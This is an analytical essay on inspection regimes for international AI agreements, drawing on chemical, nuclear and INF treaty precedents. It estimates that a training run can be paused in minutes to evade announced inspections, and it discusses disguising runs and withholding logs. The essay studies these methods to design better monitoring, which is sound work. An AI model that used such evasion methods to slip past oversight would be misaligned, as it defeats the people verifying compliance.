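The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets a time limit for nearly every step of an inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A member country that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not.

The request names the country, the airport where the inspectors will land, and the size and type of the site. The requesting country can withhold the exact location at first, but the OPCW must give it to the host country at least 12 hours before the inspectors' planned arrival.

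After the inspectors land, the two sides settle the perimeter, which is the line around the area they will inspect. The host has 24 hours to accept the requested line or propose a wider one. It must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of landing, even if they still disagree about the line. They can then negotiate there for up to 72 hours. That makes 108 hours, which is also the deadline for letting the inspectors in. (It is a coincidence that the longest pause in the cost example was also 108 hours.)

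With the minimum notice, the longest lead time that the rules allow is therefore

12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours

or five days, which is ten times the notice period. The limits are tighter for sites that the host has already declared. It must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most types of declared site the briefing before entry can take no more than three hours. The lead time is then at most 39 hours.

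The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. An operator who stopped training at the first notice and restarted when the inspectors left could therefore lose 204 hours (8.5 days). On 100,000 chips at $5.00 per chip-hour, this would cost about $100 million, nearly twice the cost of the longest pause in the earlier example.

While they wait outside, the inspectors may take air, soil and water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They also log the vehicles that leave and may search any that aren't private cars. Until they reach the site, the host has to keep this log, but only from 12 hours after the inspectors land. Even with the minimum notice, vehicles can therefore leave for a whole day before anyone has to record them.

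### A worked example

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection. In the scenario, the United States suspects an invented country of making chemical weapons at a large industrial complex, and the OPCW sends 30 inspectors.

| Event in the scenario | Hours after the formal notice |
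|---|---|
| The OPCW receives the request | 20 hours before |
| The host learns the location | 0 |
| Four inspectors land | 13 |
| Everyone has landed, and the two sides agree on the perimeter | 41 |
| The team reaches the site | 46 |
| The briefing ends | 49 |
| The inspectors enter | 121 |
| The inspection ends | 205 |

The drive to the site took only five of the 121 hours before entry. Much of the early delay came from ordinary travel problems. The two airlines each had room for only ten passengers per flight, and no charter aircraft was available, so the team arrived on four flights over 26 hours. The host would not let the first four inspectors leave the airport until the others had landed and its officials had examined the equipment. By then the talks about the perimeter had run four hours past their 24-hour limit. After the briefing, the host used the rest of its 108 hours, and the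 inspectors spent three more days outside the fence.

The organisers wrote the scenario to bring out problems, so it is better evidence of what the rules permit than of how long a typical inspection would take. Countries have only held trial runs, so there are no real inspections to measure instead.

The scenario also shows how a host might hear of an inspection before the formal notice. The United States sent its request to all 41 countries on the OPCW's Executive Council, which can stop an inspection by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Two of the host's citizens also worked for the OPCW. A leak at that stage would have told the host that inspectors were coming, but not where. A country with dozens of chemical plants would need to know the location to prepare the right one, but a country with only two or three data centres large enough for a frontier run could prepare all of them.

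### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It can visit at much shorter notice than the OPCW, mainly under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many countries have added to their basic safeguards agreements. The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to check for undeclared material and activities or resolve questions about a country's declarations. They must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but if they are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice. In exceptional circumstances they can give even less, according to *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017).

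These periods run until the inspectors get access, so the lead time should be close to the notice period. This is possible because countries approve inspectors in advance and give them multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Also, no perimeter has to be negotiated, as it does under the chemical convention, and the two-hour rule applies only when the inspectors have already made the journey. An AI treaty that copied the two-hour rule without keeping inspectors nearby would gain very little, because they would take longer than two hours to arrive.

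For routine inspections, the standard safeguards agreement requires a week's notice at the less sensitive facilities and 24 hours at the most sensitive ones. The IAEA can carry out some routine inspections unannounced or at short notice, but only at agreed points in a facility where it expects nuclear material to pass. Inspectors who arrive without warning may therefore see only a small part of the site.

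The Additional Protocol grew out of a failure in Iraq, where yearly inspections of declared facilities almost entirely missed a large secret weapons programme. Inspectors discovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Shorter notice would hardly have helped, because much of the programme was elsewhere. The protocol therefore let inspectors enter more places and required governments to provide more information, as well as allowing visits at short notice.

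A government can still refuse. The agency's head can then call for a special inspection, but Kerr and Nikitin say this could require approval from the agency's board of member countries. The 24 hours therefore apply only if the government cooperates. A refusal would at least give the other countries reason to suspect that something is wrong.

### The periods side by side

The chemical convention also provides for routine visits to industrial plants. Plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to 96 hours. Most other plants get at least 120 hours' notice and a visit of up to 24 hours. These notice periods run until the inspectors reach the plant. A suspected secret weapons site can therefore have as much time to prepare as an ordinary chemical factory, even though its formal notice is a tenth as long.

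In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. For short-notice inspections under the treaty, inspectors announced their arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after landing. The host then had nine hours to take them there. The country sometimes had more than a day to prepare, but the staff at any one base knew for certain only a few hours ahead that they would be inspected. This approach works well when inspectors can choose from a long list of sites.

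| Inspection | Minimum notice | What the notice runs to | Longest lead time with minimum notice | Maximum stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, complementary access | 24 hours | access | about 24 hours | not set in hours |
| Nuclear, another building on the same site | 2 hours, exceptionally less | access | about 2 hours | not set in hours |
| Nuclear, routine, less sensitive facility | 1 week | arrival at the facility | about 1 week | not set in hours |
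| Nuclear, unannounced | none | – | any delay at the gate | not set in hours |
| Chemical, routine, more dangerous chemicals | 48 hours | arrival at the plant | 48 hours plus briefing | 96 hours |
| Chemical, routine, most other plants | 120 hours | arrival at the plant | 120 hours plus briefing | 24 hours |
| Chemical, challenge, most declared sites | 12 hours | landing | 39 hours | 84 hours |
| Chemical, challenge, undeclared site | 12 hours | landing | 120 hours | 84 hours |
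| INF Treaty, short notice | 16 hours | landing | 9 hours after the inspectors name the site | 24 hours, or 32 by agreement |

All the lead times assume that the host obeys the rules and that the inspectors travel as planned.

### Why hosts get any warning

Governments dislike letting foreign officials into sensitive places, and for much of the Cold War they refused. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections hindered arms control. When the two sides reached agreements in the early 1970s, they relied on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence instead. Later treaties included inspections, but with limits that governments could accept, such as advance notice and a cap on the number of visits. New START, between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year.

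A government may also need time to get legal authority to open a site, since many of the sites that inspectors want to see belong to private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host government take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, but the government may not use them to hide a violation.

Secrecy is probably the main reason for the long negotiations at the gate. Inspectors who enter a military base to look for one thing may notice others. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. Companies have similar worries. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing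 trade secrets.

With enough warning, a host can hide its unrelated secrets and still let the inspectors in. Britain tested this in trial inspections of its own government sites. John Walker, a British official, told the 2002 workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided the staff prepared the site carefully. They might clear papers from desks or cover equipment. But a host that is breaking the rules can use the same hours to hide the evidence.

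The remaining reasons are practical. The host has to find escorts, transport and interpreters, and someone has to explain the safety rules. In the workshop scenario, the safety talk took an hour and covered hard hats, steel-toed boots and emergency escape equipment. The inspectors also brought hazards, including dangerous chemicals and instruments with radioactive parts, so it was reasonable for officials to check the luggage.

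Most of these reasons are weaker for a data centre, which is much less hazardous than a chemical plant. Harack and colleagues also argue that inspectors who just walk through one would learn almost nothing secret, because they would see only the layout of the building, the hardware and its connections, which are what they came to check. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI chips in the same place as military equipment, since that would make every visit more sensitive.

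Secrecy becomes a serious problem again if inspectors want to read code, training data or detailed records of what the chips did. An agreement could set a short deadline for entering the building and a longer one for examining sensitive files under agreed safeguards. The operator would then have less time to change what is happening in the machine hall but could still protect its trade secrets.

### What the inspectors were looking for

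The notice periods also reflect what inspectors expect to find. Nuclear inspectors compare a facility's records with the material on site, check seals for tampering, and wipe surfaces to collect particles for laboratory analysis. Chemical inspectors look for banned substances and what they break down into. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on missiles and the nuclear weapons on bombers. A day's warning might let a host move some of this, but it is hard to remove every trace of a chemical or to move a declared missile unnoticed.

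Inspection rules designed for chemical plants can fail badly in a data centre. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" procedure, a host may protect unrelated secrets by, for example, covering computers, logging off computer systems and switching off devices that display data. In a chemical plant, this might hide a customer list while leaving the tanks and pipes in view, but the screens and logs may be the main evidence in a data centre.

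The host does have to make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, but this might tell inspectors little. In the scenario, they could enter only five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, and all five were empty. The host also refused to let them sample some drums of waste, offering water from the treatment plant instead. The inspectors left with unanswered questions and no proof.

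Logging vehicles has a similar limitation. It could reveal a truck carrying chemicals or servers, but not data sent out over a cable.

Advance notice does less harm when inspectors only need to count chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on whether exported chips are still where their owners say they are. The company would submit its documents before the visit, and inspectors would then compare the chips' serial numbers with those reported to the US Department of Commerce. The company would therefore know about the visit in advance, but this matters little as long as the chips are hard to replace. People can still fake an inspection, which the paper illustrates with the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

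### An inspection that nobody has requested

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have so far been held only as exercises. Tucker reports that no country requested one in the first five years after the convention took effect in 1997, and none is known to have taken place since.

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of doing so at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for inspectors. Tucker lists several things that could deter a country from asking, including political considerations, the risk of exposing its intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused country will demand an inspection in return. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, adds that countries tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power protects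 the suspected violator.

The 12-hour notice period and the five-day lead time are therefore untested against a government with something to hide. The trials before 2002 had teams of only about ten people, so they did not show how long it would take to get a larger team to a big site. There is much more experience with nuclear inspections. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, although most do not investigate a suspected violation.

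For an AI agreement, monthly inspections with longer notice are more useful than short-notice inspections that nobody dares to request. Routine and random visits have an advantage because they don't require one government to accuse another.

### What AI proposals say about notice

Writers on AI agreements often borrow the challenge inspection but leave out its timetable. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting data centres "on short notice" when a violation is suspected, and cite the OPCW as a model, but do not say how many hours' notice they mean. If they mean the OPCW's rules, the notice would be short, but inspectors could still wait five days for access to an undeclared site.

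Harack and colleagues see three uses for inspectors: checking all the hardware in a data centre at the start, rechecking parts of it after repairs or in a challenge inspection, and making random visits where some checks can only be done on site. Their discussion of inspectors sets no notice period. They are more concerned about the number of inspections needed, since the world has millions of AI chips and inspecting them all frequently would be impossible. They also warn that a country could abuse challenge inspections to enter sites for unrelated reasons, which is a reason for some delay and review before each one.

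*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which surprise matters less, because none of its six largely independent layers of verification depends on inspectors arriving before a site can prepare. The layers are security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers have solved several open problems.

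The proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, which came out of a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, also specifies no notice period. Its main safeguard would be continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, and an unusual pattern would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. No government would have to make an accusation, and no request would circulate among dozens of countries. This could save a day or more before notice is given and remove one source of leaks. An operator who knew which patterns trigger an inspection could still guess that inspectors were coming.

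It is also unclear how soon short-notice inspections of AI developers could work in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections of data centres possible today. But it also describes a framework with four levels of assurance for AI audits, which includes short-notice visits only at the highest level, along with destructive tests of hardware samples and monitoring designed to detect active deception. The framework's developers think this level is not yet feasible. Surprise visits to count chips are therefore realistic much sooner than visits that could reliably establish what the chips have been used for.

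MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require a country to give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect it. Meanwhile, officials from another member country could watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that leave. This is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts people and their own cars from exit inspections and allows up to five times as long before entry.

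The 24 hours start only when the treaty's Executive Council calls for the inspection. The council must agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft sets no deadline for this decision. The host and the country that requested the inspection must also both approve the inspectors. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors, so this step shouldn't cause much delay if the countries keep the lists up to date.

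A suspected country may have had several days' warning by then. Under the draft's separate procedure for disputes, a country that suspects a violation tells the other country about its concern. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If it uses all five days and the council then calls for an inspection immediately, it gets six days' warning rather than one. The authors shortened the time for an explanation from the ten days in the chemical convention and say that even five may be too long for AI. A country that wants to avoid giving this warning can request a challenge inspection directly.

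To shorten the journey, the draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared data centre within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. That would leave another 12 hours to assemble the team and fly it in, which is tight if the inspectors start from another continent. The host meets its obligation by opening the site within 24 hours, whether or not the inspectors have arrived.

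Each country would have to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and the draft sets no limit on how long each can last. These inspections would mostly target suspected secret sites, because declared data centres would already be under continuous verification.

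## Whether a run can be gone before inspectors arrive

An operator can save and stop a frontier training run in about six minutes. Inspectors normally give at least two hours' notice, so they will almost never find a run in progress. They may still find out that it took place, because pausing a run doesn't remove the records it leaves.

### Six minutes against two hours

Suppose an operator is training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 100,000 GPUs, using Adam. The checkpoint is 28 TB. Storage that takes in 100 GB/s, which is within the range Lockwood found, needs 280 seconds to write it. Finishing the current training step takes up to 20 seconds, and the example allows an assumed minute for ending the processes. The suspension time is then

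20 + 280 + 60 = 360 seconds, or 6 minutes

If storage is ten times slower, the save takes 2,800 seconds and the total rises to 48 minutes. An operator can cut the total to 80 seconds by skipping the final save and later resuming from the latest existing checkpoint.

| | Suspension time | How many times it fits into 2 hours | Into 12 hours | Into 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save at 100 GB/s | 6 minutes | 20 | 120 | 240 |
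| Save at 10 GB/s | 48 minutes | 2.5 | 15 | 30 |
| No final save | 80 seconds | 90 | 540 | 1,080 |

Stopping a run without saving first loses little work. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a run on 504 GPUs in which 23 sessions ended abnormally, losing an average of 59 minutes of work each. A loss of 59 minutes is about 0.05% of a 90-day run.

Only a very slow save would use up the lead time. Saving would take the full two hours only if the storage wrote at less than 4 GB/s or the model had about 50 trillion parameters. It would take 12 hours only if the storage wrote at less than 0.65 GB/s, which is slower than a single good solid-state drive.

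Even during a slow save, the GPUs can stop early while the servers keep writing the checkpoint. Inspectors who arrived half an hour into the 48-minute save would find data still being written to storage, but training would already have stopped.

To catch the run in progress, inspectors would have to reach the chips within about 80 seconds of the order to stop. If they arrived between 80 seconds and six minutes after the order, they might interrupt the final save, but the operator could go back to the previous checkpoint. No team that has to pass through a gate is that fast, so only people or instruments already in the building could catch the run.

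These times are counted from when somebody gives the order. Before that, the government that receives the notice has to tell the company, and the company has to reach someone with the authority to stop the run. Steps that depend on people can take hours. When staff on the 504-GPU cluster restarted sessions by hand, the gap between sessions was typically two minutes, but the longest was more than seven hours. A delay that long would use up a two-hour lead time, though not a 12-hour one. An operator who expects inspections can avoid such a delay by keeping somebody on duty.

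### The argument in four premises

The claim that announced inspections cannot catch a training run rests on four premises:

1. The operator learns of the visit when the inspectors give notice.
2. Suspending the run takes minutes.
3. A paused cluster looks like one that is doing permitted work.
4. Nothing else at the site records the run.

If all four are true, the inspectors learn nothing. If the operator only has enough warning and can stop quickly, the inspectors find a data centre that isn't training, but they can still ask what it was used for last week.

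Most inspection rules guarantee advance warning, and even officially unannounced visits can leave enough time to suspend a run. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) describes how the IAEA inspects uranium enrichment plants. At plants below a certain size, inspectors make between 4 and 12 random visits a year, and the operator must let them into the centrifuge hall within two hours of their request. This is one of the strictest rules in nuclear inspections, and it would still give an AI developer 20 times as long as it needs.

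The operator gets no useful warning if inspectors or their instruments are always on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require continuous on-site verification at declared data centres for this reason. Waiting until late to name the site to be inspected, as inspectors did under the INF Treaty, helps little if a country has only a few large data centres.

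The evidence that suspension takes minutes is also good, at least for practiced operators, who save every hour or two and often stop runs. A team that has never done this at full scale might run into unexpected delays. When the 504-GPU cluster first loaded its training data on 60 servers, it took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no major problem. The 60 servers together made so many small requests that they overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. After the engineers fixed this, loading took less than eight minutes. A first full-scale save could go wrong in a similar way, but a run that has been going for weeks will already have exposed such problems.

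A government might be faster than any company has been. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement, and warns against treating what companies do to save money as the limit of what a state could do. A state could also pay for faster storage, so the six-minute estimate is more likely to be too high than too low for a determined and experienced operator.

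### Whether a paused cluster looks innocent

Many operators routinely move chips between training and other work. DeepSeek uses all the machines in its online service to answer users during the day and moves some of them to research and training at night, according to a DeepSeek text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing GPUs between models, describes an earlier system called Lyra that lends idle serving GPUs to training jobs and takes them back when they are needed to serve users. At companies that work like this, inspectors would have no reason to be surprised that a machine serves users in the morning after training a model overnight.

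Some runs have to pause on a timetable. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes two openly published models trained on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with many other users. For part of the project, the developers could train only at night and on weekends, and the schedule changed at short notice. Inspectors who came during the day on a weekday in that period would probably have found other people's work on the machines, even though the developers were not hiding the run.

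Other companies would find a sudden change of work harder to explain. According to *ROSE* (2026), many AI organisations have separate systems for training and for serving users. The serving machines may be in different data centres, connected to the training cluster by much slower links. If 100,000 GPUs in a training hall suddenly began to answer users, inspectors could reasonably ask where the requests were coming from and which machines had answered them the day before.

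Leaving the chips idle is conspicuous too, because it costs about $500,000 an hour at rental prices. On the 504-GPU cluster, large training sessions took up about 97% of the time, so someone visiting at a random moment would have had roughly a 1 in 30 chance of finding none running. An idle cluster would justify a question, though it isn't proof of anything.

How much a pause hides from inspectors also depends on what the agreement bans. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a beneficial model is hard to tell apart from training one for criminal misuse, because both need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. If an agreement permits some large runs and bans others, inspectors who found a cluster running would still need its code and records to tell which kind of run it was, so a pause would hide little from them. Seeing the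 chips at work is much more useful under a ban on all large-scale training, where any large run is a violation.

Hiding a run is harder if the operator must also account for the cluster's past use. Baker and colleagues propose that owners of large clusters declare what they use them for, and that verifiers check whether the declarations are accurate and complete. An operator with a secret run would then have to declare some other use for the weeks of training, and that use would have to fit the other evidence. For example, if the operator declared that the cluster had served users for three months, there should be evidence of those users.

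A company can therefore hide a training run for a day by pausing it, especially if it often moves its chips around, but disguising three months of secret training is much harder.

### What ends with the pause and what remains

The calculations and the traffic between chips end as soon as training stops, and the contents of GPU memory soon disappear. Physical signs of training, such as its pattern of power draw, end too. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy using five-second recordings. But if inspectors attached the same probe after a pause, it would show what the chip was doing at that point, not the earlier training.

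Some diagnostic data is also short-lived. Salpekar and colleagues write that Meta's fault-finding software collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and keeps less than 1 MB per GPU, only temporarily, in the servers' memory.

Much of the other evidence remains:

| Evidence | What happens to it at a pause | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and traffic between chips | ends at once | nobody, unless someone recorded it |
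| Contents of GPU memory | lost when the processes end | operator |
| Checkpoint | must remain somewhere if the run is to resume | operator |
| Monitoring logs | remain for as long as the operator keeps them | operator, sometimes partners |
| Past power use | remains on record | operator, electricity supplier |
| Purchases and imports of chips | remain on record | sellers, banks, customs |
| Knowledge of the run | remains | staff |

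The checkpoint certainly exists, but inspectors may not find it. Baker and colleagues note that stored data takes much less space than computing equipment. Once the run is finished, the operator needs to keep only the weights, and Shavit warns that people can copy them without being detected.

Monitoring logs can reveal far more about the past. Software on the 504-GPU cluster collected about 750 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds. The data for 55 days took up 126 GB, less than half a percent of a 28 TB checkpoint. Engineers later used it to identify 523 checkpoints. They could also see how the time between checkpoints changed when the developers switched to longer training texts, and that stored data had grown by about 510 TB, mostly from checkpoints. Inspectors with the same logs could work out when the cluster was training and when it stopped, even if every chip was idle when they arrived.

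Five organisations shared these measurements, including the model's developer, the cloud operator and the storage supplier. A secret project would involve as few outsiders as possible, so this example is less typical of one. Companies keep detailed logs mainly to help with repairs, and a government with a secret run could keep fewer. It would then have more trouble finding faults, which matters in a run that fails several times a day.

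Pausing a run also doesn't erase its power records. A cluster of 100,000 GB300 chips uses about 458 gigawatt-hours over a 90-day run, and pausing for a day reduces that by only about 1%. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how much computation it has done, but caution that such estimates may reveal only large violations. A monthly total also cannot show whether the chips were training or serving users. Inspectors would need more frequent readings to tell the difference. In simulations, the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* needed at least two a second.

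Inspectors can learn even less about a particular run from purchase and customs records. If the records show that a company bought 100,000 chips, inspectors can use them to help find the site and to challenge an owner who claims to have only 20,000.

The staff know what the chips were really doing. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A large run involves many people, and Meta's paper on restarting failed replicas alone has 23 authors. A pause may also create new witnesses, since engineers who have to stop a run whenever inspectors are coming will probably notice the pattern.

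Whistleblowers need protection and an incentive to report. Wasil and colleagues cite the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A government could stop its own citizens from contacting inspectors, so they suggest regular in-person interviews, which don't require employees to initiate contact.

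An ordinary commercial data centre would therefore have other records of the run. A secret government project could keep fewer records but would still have a checkpoint and staff. The outcome of the inspection depends largely on whether the inspectors have the right to see the logs and talk to people, and whether they can trust what they get.

### When training stops after every notice

A sudden stop could itself look suspicious, however. If training ends an hour after the notice and resumes an hour after the inspectors leave, the timing suggests that the operator was hiding the run. People outside the site may be able to detect these changes, because power use, heat and network traffic partly reveal what a data centre is doing.

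However, failures also stop runs. At Meta's expected rate of one failure every 18 minutes, a synchronous run on 100,000 GPUs has a 96% chance of stopping at least once in the hour after any notice, if failures come at random. On the 504-GPU cluster, which had one abnormal end every 56 hours, the chance is about 2%. On the largest clusters, where most stops last only minutes, a stop after a notice is therefore almost no evidence that the notice caused it.

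A stop that lasts the whole visit is more informative, but it can also have an innocent cause. On the 504-GPU cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the run and 3.3 hours when staff did. The longest downtime was 53 hours. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 would have outlasted almost any inspection.

Repeated coincidences are stronger evidence. Suppose inspectors count only long stops that begin between the notice and their arrival and last until they leave. Assume that an honest site has a 5% chance of such a stop at each inspection. With a lead time of 12 hours, this would mean one long stop every ten days, which is generous to the operator. Assume also that the stops are independent of each other and of the inspections. After six inspections, the results would be:

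| Long stops that coincide with an inspection | Chance at one honest site | Expected number among 100 honest sites |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 26% | 26 |
| at least 2 | 3.3% | 3 |
| at least 3 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| at least 4 | 0.009% | 0.01 |

One coincidence in six inspections is not unusual. Two would be suspicious at a single site, but inspectors who monitor 100 honest sites should expect to see two coincidences at about three of them. Four would be very hard to explain as bad luck.

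To estimate how likely it is that a site is cheating, inspectors also need to know how common cheating is. Suppose that 1 site in 100 has a secret run, and that its operator pauses the run for 90% of inspections. A coincidence is then 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely at a cheating site as at an honest one, so each coincidence multiplies the odds of cheating by 18. The odds start at 1 to 99:

| Coincidences in a row | Odds of cheating | Probability |
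|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| 2 | 324 to 99 | 77% |
| 3 | 5,832 to 99 | 98% |

Each inspection without such a stop divides the odds by 9.5.

The weakest assumption is that honest operators don't react to inspections. They might well pause to protect trade secrets, or to do maintenance while work is already disrupted. If honest operators paused for half of all inspections, a coincidence would be only 1.8 times as likely at a cheating site, and three in a row would raise the probability of cheating from 1% to just under 6%. The method therefore works much better if the agreement lets permitted runs continue during a visit and gives honest operators no reason to pause.

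Inspectors also have to know when the training stopped. A cluster that is idle when they arrive may have stopped training that morning or a month ago. Counting the stops that coincide with inspections requires measuring what the site is doing before inspectors arrive, in enough detail to tell training from other uses.

A suspicious pattern is a reason to investigate further, and an honest operator can often explain it. If a broken network switch stopped the run, there should be a replacement part or error messages from before the notice. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest steps ranging from asking for clarification to more intrusive checks and partial penalties. They also mention demanding a temporary pause of the cluster, but this would have little effect on an operator who had already paused it.

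How much the suspicion matters depends on the operator. Shavit assumes an operator that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A 15% probability that it cheated might deter such an operator if it leads to awkward questions. A government that doesn't mind being suspected would be harder to deter and might refuse the follow-up inspection.

### Why nuclear inspectors can live with advance notice

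Nuclear activities leave physical traces that are hard to remove. Boyer calls swipe samples a powerful tool for detecting highly enriched uranium where a country hasn't declared any. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, inspectors found uranium particles at two undeclared sites in Iran. There is no established equivalent of swipe sampling for AI chips. A GPU used for three months to train a banned model looks the same as one used to answer questions.

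Nuclear material is also much easier to track than data. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation. Moving them also reduces the amount left at the original site. IAEA inspectors can weigh a cylinder holding several tonnes of uranium compound to within about 1 to 5 kilograms, so they have a good chance of noticing if a substantial amount is missing. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so inspectors have no missing material to detect.

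Because of these traces, the IAEA can base its inspection schedule on how long a violation takes rather than on how quickly someone could stop it. According to Boyer, the agency aims to detect the diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 within a month if the uranium is highly enriched, and of 75 kilograms within a year if it is less enriched. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* relates such goals to the time a country would need to convert the material for use in a weapon, and notes that the goals determine how often inspectors visit.

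Boyer also estimates that Iran's Natanz plant would have needed about 117 days to turn its low-enriched uranium into enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Inspectors visiting monthly would have come at least three times in that period. Even if the plant had stopped before each visit, they could have looked for particles left in the weeks between visits.

The same reasoning applies to a 90-day training run. If inspectors can see only what the chips are doing on the day of a visit, extra visits only force the operator to pause more often, and each long visit makes the run about 5% longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets the far higher target of making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. But if inspectors have reliable records of the previous 55 days, the period for which the 504-GPU cluster's data survived, two visits are enough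 to cover the whole run. They could come on days 55 and 90 and announce both visits well in advance.

The records must be out of the operator's control, however, or the operator can withhold them, as Iran did. From February 2021 it denied the IAEA access to recorded data from the plants that make its centrifuges, and in June 2022 it forced the agency to remove its monitoring equipment from those plants and several others. The agency reinstalled some of the cameras in May 2023 but still couldn't see the recordings. An AI agreement that relied on logs stored at the data centre would have the same weakness, even if the logs were accurate.

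## Inspection arrangements that do not depend on surprise

Because an operator can stop a run in about six minutes, inspections have to rely on something other than surprise, such as permanent inspectors, continuous measurements or saved records. Permanent inspectors need no new technology. Electrical measurements have revealed hidden training within seconds or hours, but only on a single GPU and in simulations. Inspectors can use saved records to confirm what an operator has declared, but not that it has declared everything.

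### Living beside the factory

The best precedent is the monitoring of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, but the factory kept assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the inspections, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long. Occasional visits could not have shown which missiles had left between them, so the treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Utah.

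American inspectors arrived at the Votkinsk missile factory in July 1988. According to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, four people on each shift patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and monitored every vehicle and railcar that came out. They could not enter the factory, but they could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could pick a canister and have it opened.

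The INF inspections ended in May 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the US defence agency that ran them. By then Americans were also monitoring the factory under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles. They were still there in December 2009, when The Washington Times (2009) reported that they were about to leave.

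The arrangement depended on the host's cooperation. In March 1990, during a dispute over the inspectors' scanner, two railcars carrying missiles left unscanned. The Americans saw this and protested at once, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

Stopping the assembly line for a day would have gained the Soviets nothing, because the inspectors would still have been there when it started again. Pausing a training run would likewise gain a developer nothing if inspectors stayed on site. But inspectors at a data centre need access to the inside as well as a watch on the gates, because someone can send a model out over a cable.

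MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips in any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This access would last at least until remote monitoring is reliable. Medium-sized training runs could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. According to the draft, the United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants.

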